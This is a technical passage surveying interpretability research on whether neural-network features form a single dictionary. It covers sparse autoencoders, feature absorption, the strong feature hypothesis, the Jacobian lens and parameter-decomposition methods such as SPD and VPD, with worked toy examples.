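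The part of the activations that a sparse dictionary fails to reconstruct could contain rare features that a larger dictionary would find, or structure that no sparse dictionary describes well. Either way, because some error remains, several different dictionaries could fit the activations about equally well.

### The network or the data

Agreement between dictionaries is evidence that the activations have a definite sparse structure, but this structure need not come from anything the network does. If a layer only copies its input, and each input is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, every good SAE would find the same vectors, even though the layer computes nothing with them.

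As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting entries were stable, so the stable entries in the trained model depend on what it learned, not just on its architecture. Automated descriptions did not distinguish the two networks, because entries from the random one could also score highly for interpretability.

The control doesn't separate features that the network uses from patterns it has merely absorbed from its training text. Peng and colleagues' comparison across text collections has a similar limit. Finding the same directions in different collections suggests that the directions don't depend on one sample. But all the texts passed through the same network, and collections of English text share many subjects.

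Matches between different networks reflect the data more than matches within one network do. In the largest SAEs for their two embedding models, each with 131,072 entries, Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 pairs whose activity across the same texts had a correlation of at least 0.7. The pairs included entries for trade tariffs and for trigonometric half-angle identities. Two networks with different weights are likely to share such features because they are useful for describing text. Both networks may well use them, but none of these comparisons tests whether anything later in the network uses the directions.

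## Circuits that use different sets of directions

Even if a layer's activation vectors have exactly one good sparse dictionary, later circuits may read variables that aren't in it. Lucius Bushnaq made this argument in an online post and concluded that a model's features need not form a basis for its activations, or even a dictionary.

### Three assumptions

Bushnaq separated three assumptions that researchers often make together. Here a(x) is the activation vector for input x, and fᵢ is the direction of feature i.

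- Each feature is a single number, cᵢ(x).
- A linear projection approximately recovers this number, so cᵢ(x) ≈ fᵢ · a(x).
- The activation vector is the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, so a(x) = Σ cᵢ(x)fᵢ.

A vector has a component along every direction, so any number of circuits can read different components of the same vector, and those components need not add up to it. The sum therefore doesn't follow from the linear projection, though Bushnaq suspected that many researchers think it does.

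He guessed that linear projection mostly holds in real models and that the other two assumptions fail. The circles and curves in language models already count against the assumption that each feature is a single number. His example concerns only the assumption about the sum. In it, he takes linear projection and single numbers as given, along with the more basic assumption that a model has elementary features.

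### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

A language model could have 1,000 features for animals, such as elephant, giraffe and parrot, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. If all these directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace that also has 50 axes for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, the elephant direction is a particular combination of the 50 attributes.

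Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, and one of these might make the model more likely to mention allergies when a furry animal is in the room. Circuits that have nothing to do with animals may also use the size attribute, for houses and economies. The network uses all 1,050 variables, so all of them are features.

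One can write the activation vector for an elephant as the elephant direction alone, or as a sum of 50 attribute directions, each scaled by the value elephants have for that attribute. Each description gives the whole vector, so adding the two gives a vector twice as long.

Describing a network with one set of units makes some circuits look simple and others complicated. In a diagram with animals as the units, a circuit that looks up facts about elephants has one connection, but a circuit that reads size has a small connection to each of the 1,000 animals. In a diagram with attributes as the units, the size circuit has one connection, but a circuit that responds to "cat" together with "space" needs about 50 connections for "cat".

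### The same problem in a plane

Two attributes and two animals are enough to show the problem. Let e₁ = (1, 0) stand for "cute" and e₂ = (0, 1) for "furry". A bunny is cute and furry, at (0.71, 0.71), and a dolphin is cute and the opposite of furry, at (0.71, −0.71). The attribute directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the animal directions. Each pair is therefore a basis of the plane in the strict sense, and this version involves no superposition.

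When the activation vector is a bunny, the projections are 1 for bunny, 0 for dolphin, 0.71 for cute and 0.71 for furry. The animal directions contribute 1 × (0.71, 0.71), and the attribute directions contribute (0.71, 0) + (0, 0.71), which is the same vector. The total is (1.41, 1.41) instead of (0.71, 0.71).

Halving all the coefficients corrects the sum. We can see how this affects the circuits by calculating how much each dictionary entry contributes to the value that a circuit reads.

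| Description of the bunny | Coefficients | Input to a circuit that reads "bunny" | Input to a circuit that reads "cute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals only | bunny 1 | 1 from bunny | 0.71 from bunny |
| Attributes only | cute 0.71, furry 0.71 | 0.5 from cute, 0.5 from furry | 0.71 from cute |
| Both, halved | bunny 0.5, cute 0.35, furry 0.35 | 0.5 from bunny, 0.25 from cute, 0.25 from furry | 0.35 from bunny, 0.35 from cute |

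Each circuit receives the correct total in every row, but in the last row half its input comes from entries that belong to the other set. Keeping the full coefficients and halving the directions instead would give the same inputs. In the larger example, the elephant circuit would get half its input from the elephant entry and the rest from 50 attributes, while the size circuit would be connected to 1,000 animals as well as to size. Every circuit now looks complicated, whereas each single description kept some circuits simple.

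A dictionary can therefore contain all 1,050 directions, but if the directions keep their full length, its coefficients can't be the values that the circuits read.

### Whether the attributes are the real units

Several commenters replied that the attributes are the real features, because the animals can't vary independently of them. In the plane, adding 1.41 times "furry" to a dolphin produces exactly a bunny. In the larger example, the model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both had the same 50 attributes. The commenters argued that to represent a tiny, furry, pink elephant, the model would need a separate label direction for "elephant" that stays the same whatever the attributes are.

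Bushnaq accepted that representing an animal always represents its attributes too, but thought this mattered less in 50 dimensions. The elephant direction typically has a component of about 1/√50, or 0.14, along any one attribute, which is no more than the overlap between two random directions in the same space. The model can therefore add "tiny" to "elephant" and change the elephant reading by only about 0.14. Seven such additions could change it by a full unit if the changes all had the same sign, but the same is true of random feature directions. As a side effect, a cute rabbit scores higher on cuteness than either "cute" or "rabbit" alone. Bushnaq did not find this strange, since human associations seem to work similarly.

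He also argued that calling the attributes the base units would not make the animal circuits any easier to find. Every feature in a hidden layer is also a combination of neurons, but a diagram drawn in neurons can be very hard to understand.

Bushnaq then offered a version in which the animals occupy 100 dimensions, 50 for the attributes and 50 for a label, which is a random direction for each animal. He expected the same problem, but whether it arises depends on what the animal circuits read. If they read only the label, each activation vector can be written as a label plus 50 attributes, and the coefficients match what both kinds of circuit read. The problem remains only if the circuits read an animal's whole direction, including its attributes. Reading the whole direction spreads random interference over twice as many dimensions, but it also makes similar animals harder to tell apart,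 so it isn't obvious which training would favour. One of the commenters who wanted labels gave a reason to expect some mixing. If the training text never mentions a pink elephant, nothing stops an elephant circuit from reading "elephant plus grey".

### Further training and mixed descriptions

Another commenter suggested that further training would expose the lack of a separate elephant concept. Suppose a circuit stores the fact that elephants are afraid of mice. Without a label for elephants, it has to check for attributes such as grey, big and mammal. Suppose the model then learns to represent which animals are worth a lot of points in Scrabble. New circuits may check for the Scrabble attribute as well as the original ones, while the mouse circuit, which the new data never involve, still checks only for the originals. The two circuits would then no longer read the same variable, whereas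 in a model with labels they would at least share the label.

Bushnaq agreed that an interpretability tool should not treat the two as one feature and should instead show two circuits that read related but different directions. But he pointed out that this can also happen in a model with ordinary feature directions. Training may move the elephant direction slightly to reduce interference with newly learned features, while an older circuit continues to read the old direction. This answers the objection that the example is peculiar. But if every circuit can read a slightly different elephant direction, "the elephant feature" refers to a family of similar directions, and the number of features depends on how finely one distinguishes them.

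A third group of comments looked for a compromise that describes each input with whichever units make the description shortest. A bunny would be "bunny", and an unusually cute one would be "bunny + 0.2 cute". The second description takes two entries, whereas using only attributes could take 50, and using only animals would mean adding small amounts of many other animals to get the extra cuteness.

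The mixed description is shorter, but its coefficients differ from what the circuits read. In the plane, "bunny + 0.2 cute" is the vector (0.91, 0.71), so a circuit that reads cuteness gets 0.91, not 0.2. A short description of an activation vector is not necessarily a short description of what the network does with it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, later made this point about their own method, which looks for short descriptions of the weights a model uses on each input. They called a short description of the weights a proxy for a short description of the computation, and said that nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

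### What activations can't determine

The atomic-features theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg applies here if one animal is active at a time, with varying strength, and no two animals have nearly parallel directions. The animal dictionary is then the only dictionary of 1,000 entries that can represent every activation vector with a single entry. It is the sparsest dictionary, but it leaves out size and furriness, which circuits also read.

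The post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, written at the research organisation Apollo Research, draws a general distinction between features of the activations and features of the model. Features of the activations give a short description of the activation vectors at one layer. Features of the model give the simplest diagram of the whole computation, with the fewest connections. The post has several examples in which the two differ:

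- Later layers read an object's colour and shape separately, but an SAE learns one entry for each combination, such as "blue square", because that code is sparser.
- A model takes two numbers as input and treats them as independent. In the data, they always fall on a complicated curve. The activations reflect the curve, although no part of the model makes use of it.
- Ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads one weighted sum of them. The other nine perpendicular directions are by-products, but nothing in the activations marks them as such.

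In the x² example, the important direction is easy to see in the next layer's weights. It is much harder to find if a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons, because the functions' subspaces then overlap. Directions from those subspaces might even look meaningful, since they would be active on related inputs.

One reader objected that one could discover colour and shape in the coloured shapes without examining later layers, because the difference between a blue square and a red square is the same as the difference between a blue circle and a red circle. The reply was that this structure may be present in the activations whether or not the model uses it. Another reader thought descriptions at more than one level were useful, and pointed out that researchers could still work out the model's own units by following the features through later layers. That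 seems right for the coloured shapes, where one dictionary matches everything the later layers read, but it would not be enough for the animals, where a different dictionary suits each of the two sets of circuits.

Bushnaq's suggestion was to start from the weights, and to infer the features from the directions that circuits read and write.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, raised a broader doubt about the strong claim that networks represent all or nearly all of their features as directions. Smith considered the weak claim, that networks represent some or many features this way, well supported, but thought the strong claim was speculative because finding many linear features is little evidence that everything else is linear.

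Much research also assumes that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. Together with the strong claim, this implies that a long enough list of features would describe the model's whole computation. Some AI safety proposals depend on this because they involve listing a model's features and checking that each one is safe.

Smith gave two reasons to doubt that every direction has a single meaning. A network may need internal variables that have a simple role but match nothing in its input or output, such as a counter for how many times it has repeated a step. A direction's role may also depend on the circuit. When Smith studied relative clauses in small language models, some SAE entries seemed to indicate whether a noun was singular or plural, but many of these seemed to have narrower roles on the texts that activated them most.

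The argument against the strong claim comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can behave as if it knows something without storing it anywhere. A chess program might follow the rule for moving a knight using many circuits, none of which contains the rule. If AlphaZero prefers a move because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, it may have a variable for the preference without representing the reasons. Some knowledge has to work like this. If a model recognises Arabic by activating an "Arabic" feature, one still has to explain how it computes that feature, and explaining each feature by another would never end.

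This argument is stronger against the list than against the linear claim. If a feature is a variable that the network represents and uses, then a rule the network follows but doesn't represent is not a feature, and every feature could still have a direction. But the list would leave out the rule, so it would not describe the whole computation. Bushnaq's example also separates the two claims. In the animal model, every feature is a direction and a list of all 1,050 would be complete, but one would still need to know which circuits read which directions. Smith's terminology does not cover this case, because Smith defines "atoms" as directions into which one can decompose the activation vector.

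Commenters questioned whether anyone could test the strong claim. One thought that current methods couldn't distinguish a model with nonlinear features from a model whose features are linear but incomprehensible. Smith agreed that these are different possibilities and that good tests are hard to design, but argued that a mechanism that has a clear function and doesn't fit the linear account would be evidence against it. Smith's example was the circular representations of days and months that Engels and colleagues found. One could keep the hypothesis by defining "feature" more loosely, but it would then predict less.

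The strong claim limits the form of the variables but not the operations on them, so ordinary MLP layers, which another commenter raised as possible counterexamples because they are nonlinear, don't necessarily contradict it. A nonlinear layer can still read and write linear features. The commenter who had doubted that current methods could test the claim also reported, from a study with collaborators, that steering models by adding a direction worked poorly for many concepts. This commenter took the failures as a sign that those concepts are not linear, and so as weak evidence against the strong claim, but steering could also fail because the method found the wrong direction.

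A theoretical argument also favours directions. A flat decision boundary picks out the direction perpendicular to it, which is a reason to expect a layer that makes decisions about a variable to represent that variable along a line. Smith replied that the many robust examples were better evidence than any such argument.

Smith later judged the essay too cautious, and thought the endless chain of explanations ruled out any version of the hypothesis in which every feature has its own meaning. Smith found it more defensible, though still doubtful, that models compute mainly with directions that may mean nothing to people.

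### Evidence from trained models

Bushnaq gave only a general reason to expect cases like the animals: language models contain many circuits, which don't obviously need to share a basis. Demonstrating such a case would require finding one circuit that reads an attribute and another that reads an item from the same activations. Several studies have found parts of this.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that a sparse code can hide an attribute that the model uses. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and examined its activations with published SAEs. One SAE entry seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on the word "short", where an entry for "short" itself was active instead. The "short" entry's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier used for "starts with S", about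 a fifth of the S entry's similarity. But the "short" entry was about five times as active as the S entry usually was, so it contributed about as much of the classifier's direction as the S entry usually did.

Removing the "short" entry greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers took the S direction out of that entry, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the model uses a direction shared with other S words to identify the first letter, while only the "short" entry is active in the SAE. This matches the "animals only" row of the table, with "short" as the animal and "starts with S" as the attribute.

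Chanin and colleagues called this *absorption* and found it in all the hundreds of SAEs they tested. They explained it with a toy example of four perpendicular features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE merged both directions into the specific feature's entry and switched off the general entry whenever the specific one was active. This let it represent both features with one active entry instead of two.

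A correct dictionary exists in that example, because the four features add up to the activation vector. The SAE learned a different one only because merging features gives a sparser code. The same may be true of "short", if the model represents it as "starts with S" plus something else. Absorption therefore shows that the sparsest code may not match the directions circuits use, but all the circuits could still share one dictionary. Absorption may also be avoidable. Chanin and colleagues doubted that changing an SAE's size or sparsity could solve the problem, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg kept a general entry for words starting with "a" by allowing more entries to be active.

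Researchers now measure absorption routinely. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, measures it by finding words where a linear classifier can identify the first letter, but the SAE's main entries for that letter supply less of the classifier's direction than the activation contains. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), an entry for S is active on seven of ten words that start with S, and other entries fully make up for its absence on the remaining three, so the absorption score is 30%.

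A more natural case comes from the line-breaking study, where Claude 3.5 Haiku needs the length of every token to count the characters in a line. Gurnee and colleagues found dictionary entries for token length, but none of them were active on some common tokens. They suspected that the entries for those tokens had partly absorbed the length. If so, the counting circuit reads an attribute that the dictionary doesn't list separately for those tokens, while other circuits presumably need the token's identity.

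Numbers also share attributes. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that many kinds of language model represent numbers with repeating patterns of period 2, 5 and 10, and that in some of them a linear classifier can recover a number's remainder after division. In such a model, the vector for 17 represents both that particular number and attributes such as being odd. Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama that add numbers using patterns with these periods. Neither study showed a second circuit that reads 17 as a whole.

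The animals' attributes are rarely zero, but a sparse method can still learn frequently active attributes. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs learn some entries that are active very often, for example to track position or part of speech. These entries tend to come in opposite pairs that reconstruct one direction. When the researchers removed the subspace of these entries from the activations and retrained the SAEs, fewer such entries appeared, so they seem to reflect the activations rather than a quirk of training. In Bushnaq's example, however, an SAE would gain little by learning the attributes, because the animal entries already reconstruct everything in the subspace.

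Methods that start from the weights provide the closest comparisons. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) studied a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions and then passes them through an identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. The method split the first matrix into five pieces, one for each feature, but split the identity matrix into only two. The first matrix distinguishes five directions in a plane that the second treats as a whole. Because the identity matrix was built into the network, this result shows that the method can detect such a difference, but not that training tends to produce one.

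Bushnaq and colleagues found overlapping directions in a language model with 67 million parameters. They split the matrix that one attention layer uses to compute its keys, which help determine the earlier tokens a head attends to, into pieces. One piece responds to the word "it". Another responds most strongly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". Both interact with a piece of the query matrix that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and so help to detect phrases like "it is" and "there are". Another piece of the key matrix responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines, while a fourth responds only to newlines and the ends of texts. The layer therefore checks the same activation vector both for a specific token and for a group of tokens that includes it.

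This still doesn't rule out a shared dictionary. If the directions that circuits read are independent, one can always choose a dictionary in which each circuit has exactly one connection. For instance, a network in the plane that read only "bunny" and "cute" could use the basis (0, 1.41) and (1, −1), whose coordinates are those two readings. The conflict arises only when circuits read more directions than the subspace has dimensions, as with four directions in a plane or 1,050 in 50 dimensions. The attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied uses 15 pieces for queries, 48 for keys and 226 for values. These 289 pieces all read the same vector of 768 numbers, so their directions could all be independent.

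## Finding units in the computation instead of the activations

A dictionary can describe a layer's activation vectors well and still leave out directions that later circuits use, as in the example with animals and attributes. Some researchers therefore choose their units by what the network does with its activations. They either use the later layers to select directions in activation space or split the weights into parts and work out the directions afterwards.

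### Dropping what later layers ignore

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea that a layer's features form a basis in the strict sense, with axes that don't line up with the neurons. Like the rotation search proposed in 2022, its method aims for sparse connections between neighbouring layers, but it calculates the new axes directly.

The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. In each layer, it first applies principal component analysis to the activation vectors, drops directions along which they hardly vary, and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then computes the Jacobian to the next layer for many inputs, stacks the Jacobians on top of each other, finds the perpendicular directions that most strongly affect the next layer, and drops those that have no effect.

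Suppose the next layer computes only 3x₁ + 4x₂ from two rescaled coordinates. One step along u = (0.6, 0.8) changes this output by 5, while one step along v = (−0.8, 0.6) does not change it. The method therefore keeps u and drops v. Principal component analysis alone would keep both, because the activations vary as much along v as along u.

This worked fairly well on small networks. In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, Bushnaq and colleagues found that principal component analysis kept about 14 directions in the middle layer that seemed irrelevant to the output, while the new basis kept three. In a small image classifier, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, and one direction per layer separated animals from vehicles. When the researchers set the activation along that direction to its average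 for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This gave the network part of the answer, but the increase still shows that later layers use the direction.

The method did not help much with language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. The researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections without raising the loss by more than 0.1, but they could do the same with the basis from principal component analysis. They suspected that their basic assumption was wrong and that language models have more features than dimensions.

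That is plausible, but the method could also fail when a suitable basis exists, because it ranks directions by strength rather than sparsity. If the next layer computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and −4x₁ + 3x₂, it responds with strength 5 to every direction in the plane. The method then can't distinguish u and v from the other directions, even though u and v, unlike the original axes, make the connections sparse. The poor result on GPT-2 is therefore only weak evidence of superposition.

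### A direction for every word

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), finds directions in a language model's activations without assuming a basis. In each layer, it gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction, according to how activations in that layer affect the model's later output.

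For a given layer, the researchers compute the Jacobian from the residual stream at one position in a text to the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. They average this over positions and a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. The model's unembedding matrix W_U turns final vectors into a score for each token, so each row of W_U J corresponds to one token and gives the direction in which a small change to the activation vector would, on average, raise that token's score most. Averaging matters because an activation can make a word likely in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

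The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token in the middle of the sentence, the top-scoring words changed from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. In another example, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when the researchers swapped the components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby".

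These directions form a dictionary. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so an activation vector can be written as a combination of token directions in many ways. The lens therefore uses only sparse, nonnegative combinations, usually of at most 25 tokens. These account for at most 10% of the variance in activations, so the lens describes a small part of what a layer contains. If the model has a larger dictionary of features, these directions would be a subset of it.

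That small part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers split the model's vectors for various concepts into a part that the token directions could describe, which held 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They rescaled the two parts to the same size and used each to swap one concept for another. The first part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

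Some difference is unsurprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The number of directions also depends on the vocabulary rather than the model's computation, so a model with a different vocabulary would get a different dictionary. The basic lens has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. It can show which directions the model can put into words, but not which directions all of its circuits use.

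### Splitting up the weights

A network's weights can be written as one long list, which is a point in *parameter space*. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting this list into a sum of parameter components, each meant to carry out one step of the network's algorithm. They made three demands:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
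- The network needs only a few of them to produce its output on any given input.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

Each of these demands rules out useless answers. Without the first, the components could give the right outputs by a method the network doesn't use. Without the second, every weight could be its own component, and without the last, the whole network could count as one component.

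Three directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ at 120 degrees in a plane illustrate how the demands work together. A matrix with these directions as its columns turns three feature strengths into a vector in the plane. Splitting the matrix into its two rows gives two pieces, but most inputs need both. Splitting it by column gives three pieces, each with one column of the original and zeros elsewhere. When only the first feature is active, the second and third pieces output zero, so removing them doesn't change the result. The column split has more pieces, but it needs only one for each active feature.

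Each of these pieces is a *rank-one* matrix, written uvᵀ. It takes the dot product of its input with the read direction v, then outputs the write direction u scaled by the result. Any matrix can be split into a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and parameter decomposition uses the network's behaviour to choose among them.

### From fixed numbers to random removal

The first method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), runs the network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then reruns the network with only the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. Two further penalties encourage the components to sum to the network's original weights and to have low rank.

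Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. One was the toy model of superposition. Another used 50 neurons to approximate the function x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, and a third spread those neurons over two layers. APD mostly found one component per feature or function, but some components also handled part of another component's feature or function.

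The method was impractical for larger networks. Every component was as big as the whole network, and the results were good only within a narrow range of k that researchers would not normally know in advance. In the superposition models, the components were also about 10% too small.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), published five months later, addresses these problems by splitting each matrix separately into rank-one *subcomponents*. There may be more of these than the matrix has rows or columns. Instead of fixing how many are active, SPD trains small networks to predict each subcomponent's *causal importance* g on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). During training, it replaces the matrix with

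W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where the sum runs over the subcomponents and each m_c is a random number between g_c and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can be reduced by any amount. Training requires the output to stay the same and penalises large values of g, so a subcomponent should score highly only when the network needs it.

SPD recovered the directions in the superposition models almost perfectly, with lengths within about 3% of the true ones. On the network with 50 neurons, both SPD and APD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function. They disagreed on the matrix that reads from the neurons, which APD had also split into about 100 pieces. SPD found 50 pieces that were always active together, and so amounted to one large component. The developers concluded that APD was wrong because k had been badly chosen.

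The disagreement shows how easily a setting can produce a plausible but mistaken list of units, even in a toy network. That network was also an easier test than it seemed. Its 100 input directions lie in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, so they are independent, and a method can find them without handling superposition. One of the developers later agreed that it was a weaker test than they had hoped.

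### Why an adversary chooses what to remove

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD's successor, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026. The main change from SPD is that VPD also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

Removing all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once is a weak test because their effects can cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem unneeded, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5. VPD therefore requires the output to stay the same no matter which of the unneeded subcomponents are removed, fully or partly.

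This stricter demand also excludes lookup tables. A lookup table could have a separate component to reproduce the network's output on each training example, and treat all the other components as unneeded for that example. It would match the network on every training example but reveal nothing about the network. If the other components really were unneeded, switching some of them back on should do no harm, but here it would ruin the output.

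The same reasoning explains why parameter decomposition should not split features indefinitely, as sparse autoencoders can. Suppose a matrix leaves every point in a plane unchanged, and its inputs are 24 points on a circle in that plane, one for each hour of the day. We could try splitting the matrix into 24 subcomponents, each of which reads one hour's direction and writes the same direction. The output is correct when only the matching subcomponent is on, but it is 12 times too long when all 24 are on, because the others also respond to directions that overlap with theirs. This split therefore fails, and two subcomponents that are always active together are enough.

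Random removals can miss failures of this kind when many small effects cancel out. Suppose 10,000 subcomponents that count as unneeded each shift an output by 0.01, half up and half down. If their effects simply add, random masks will typically change the output by about 0.3, but removing only the subcomponents that push it up will change it by 50. VPD searches for such combinations by gradient ascent, adjusting the masks step by step to make the predictions as different as possible from the original ones. It then trains the subcomponents to keep the predictions close to the originals under these masks, while still using random masks.

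VPD also has a new penalty that encourages simplicity, because a rank-one subcomponent can still do more than one thing. If two unrelated mechanisms read v₁ and v₂ but write along the same direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which still has rank one. The penalty grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent is needed, so two rarely used subcomponents are penalized less than one that combines their uses.

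### What VPD found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices. Only 9,972 were ever noticeably needed, and the model needed about 205 of those (2.1%) at each position in a text.

The table compares the model's prediction loss under different treatments. All rows except the first leave out the small remainder that makes the subcomponents add up exactly to the weights.

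| Treatment | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 |
| Unneeded subcomponents randomly reduced | 2.84 |
| Subcomponents with zero importance removed | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the 205 subcomponents reproduce a noticeably worse model. The adversary does more damage, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore completely changes the model's predictions.

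The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, and the number in use stayed about the same. For comparison, they trained *transcoders*, which learn a sparse dictionary for predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, and found that larger transcoders used more dictionary entries. The stable number of subcomponents is encouraging, though it doesn't show that separate runs find the same ones.

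A small circuit can be misleading. For example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Researchers searched for a small set of subcomponents that could produce this prediction and found six. The probability rose to 0.895 when the others were removed, and to 0.969 when they were randomly reduced instead. The six also had an appealing interpretation, in which some carried gender forward from "princess" and others reflected the fact that "lost" often comes before a word like "her". But an adversary that could alter only the remaining subcomponents reduced the probability to less than 0.0005.

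When the researchers required the set to withstand an adversary, they needed 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could lower the probability only to 0.443. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word but leave out most of the computation behind it, including parts that suppress other words. This is a good reason to distrust circuits that researchers have tested only by removing everything else at once.

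### From components to features

Braun and colleagues suggested defining features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". This reverses the usual order of finding features first and then looking for the circuits that connect them. Under this definition, dog heads and car fronts would be two features only if the network has separate components for them.

Each subcomponent uvᵀ gives two directions, since it reads from the activations along v and writes along u. To find out what it reads and writes, researchers look at the texts in which it matters to the network's output. The dot product of v with the activation vector also shows how strongly the subcomponent responds, even on inputs where later layers don't use the result.

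A feature's read direction can differ from its write direction. Suppose an earlier layer writes two features along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. A later circuit that uses only the first feature reads along (1, −0.58), whose dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and about 0 with (0.5, 0.87). A list with only one direction per feature would omit this difference.

Circuits can also read overlapping directions from the same activation vector without the double counting that occurs with animals and attributes. Parameter decomposition requires the pieces to sum to the network's weights, but it doesn't require the activation vector to be the sum of everything circuits read from it.

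Bushnaq and colleagues edited a write direction to test whether such directions are useful. They found several subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed one subcomponent's write direction to promote the letter "o", which made the model predict a surprised face. A small adjustment to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, did better. When trained on only ten examples, the adjustment disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but unrelated text more. The researchers said they had picked an unusually favourable case.

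Sometimes the weights determine a subspace but no particular directions in it. In the toy network with an identity matrix, for example, SPD splits that matrix into two subcomponents, but its choice is arbitrary because any perpendicular pair of directions would work. The choice does no harm if one groups the subcomponents into a single component, but their separate directions then have no meaning. The separate directions within a component that rotates the hour circle would also have no meaning.

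### Counting circuits

In an online discussion of SPD, one of its developers argued that superposition lets a network represent more variables than its activation space has dimensions, but doesn't let it have more circuits than weights. If this is right, SPD's components could form a basis in the strict sense even when the features can't.

Parameter space has more dimensions than activation space. A layer with 768 numbers has at most 768 independent directions, but a 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries and can be a sum of up to that many independent matrices. The three directions in the plane add up to zero, so they are dependent. But the matrices w₁w₁ᵀ, w₂w₂ᵀ and w₃w₃ᵀ, each of which reads one of these directions and writes it back, are independent, because none is a weighted sum of the others. Features that can't form a basis of the plane can therefore belong to circuits that are independent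 in parameter space.

The claim that circuits can *never* outnumber weights is harder to defend. If there are more components than weights, the components must be linearly dependent, but none of the three demands requires independence. For example, five matrices can add up to a matrix with four entries. Dependent components are hard to tell apart, though. If a third component equals the sum of the first two, keeping the first two gives the same network as keeping only the third, so an experiment that removes components can't always determine which of them the network used. This is a reason to prefer independent components, but it doesn't prove that all circuits are independent.

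The claim also depends on defining circuits as pieces that sum to the network's weights. In principle, one weight can control any number of behaviours. For a suitable set of inputs x, choosing the right w can give sin(wx) any pattern of positive and negative outputs. Those behaviours do not correspond to separate pieces of w, so parameter decomposition would not count them as separate circuits. The developer expected circuits to sum in this way because they do in the existing theory of circuits in superposition, and because attempts to find a general theory without this property had failed.

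The language model is not a test of the limit, because its 9,972 subcomponents in use average only about 415 per matrix. That is far fewer than the number of entries in each matrix, and fewer even than the 768 dimensions of the residual stream.

### Scale, settings and uniqueness

Researchers have tried VPD only on models that are small by current standards. VPD's developers examined only a few of the language model's behaviours in detail. Some subcomponents still seemed to have several meanings. For example, one that helps carry the gender of "princess" also responds in various other contexts, perhaps mainly scientific ones.

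The three demands conflict, so every version of the method minimises a weighted sum of penalties, whose weights researchers have to choose. In SPD, too small an importance penalty left several subcomponents active for one function, while too large a penalty split the large output component into pieces that did not reproduce the network well. Any tiny penalty would work in an idealised case with no noise and no interference from inactive components, but trained networks don't meet those conditions.

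The measure of simplicity is also a guess. Rank and frequency of use are easy to calculate, but a rank-one matrix could still take part in a complicated computation when its output passes through many neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to think their choice is the best. A different measure could favour different components.

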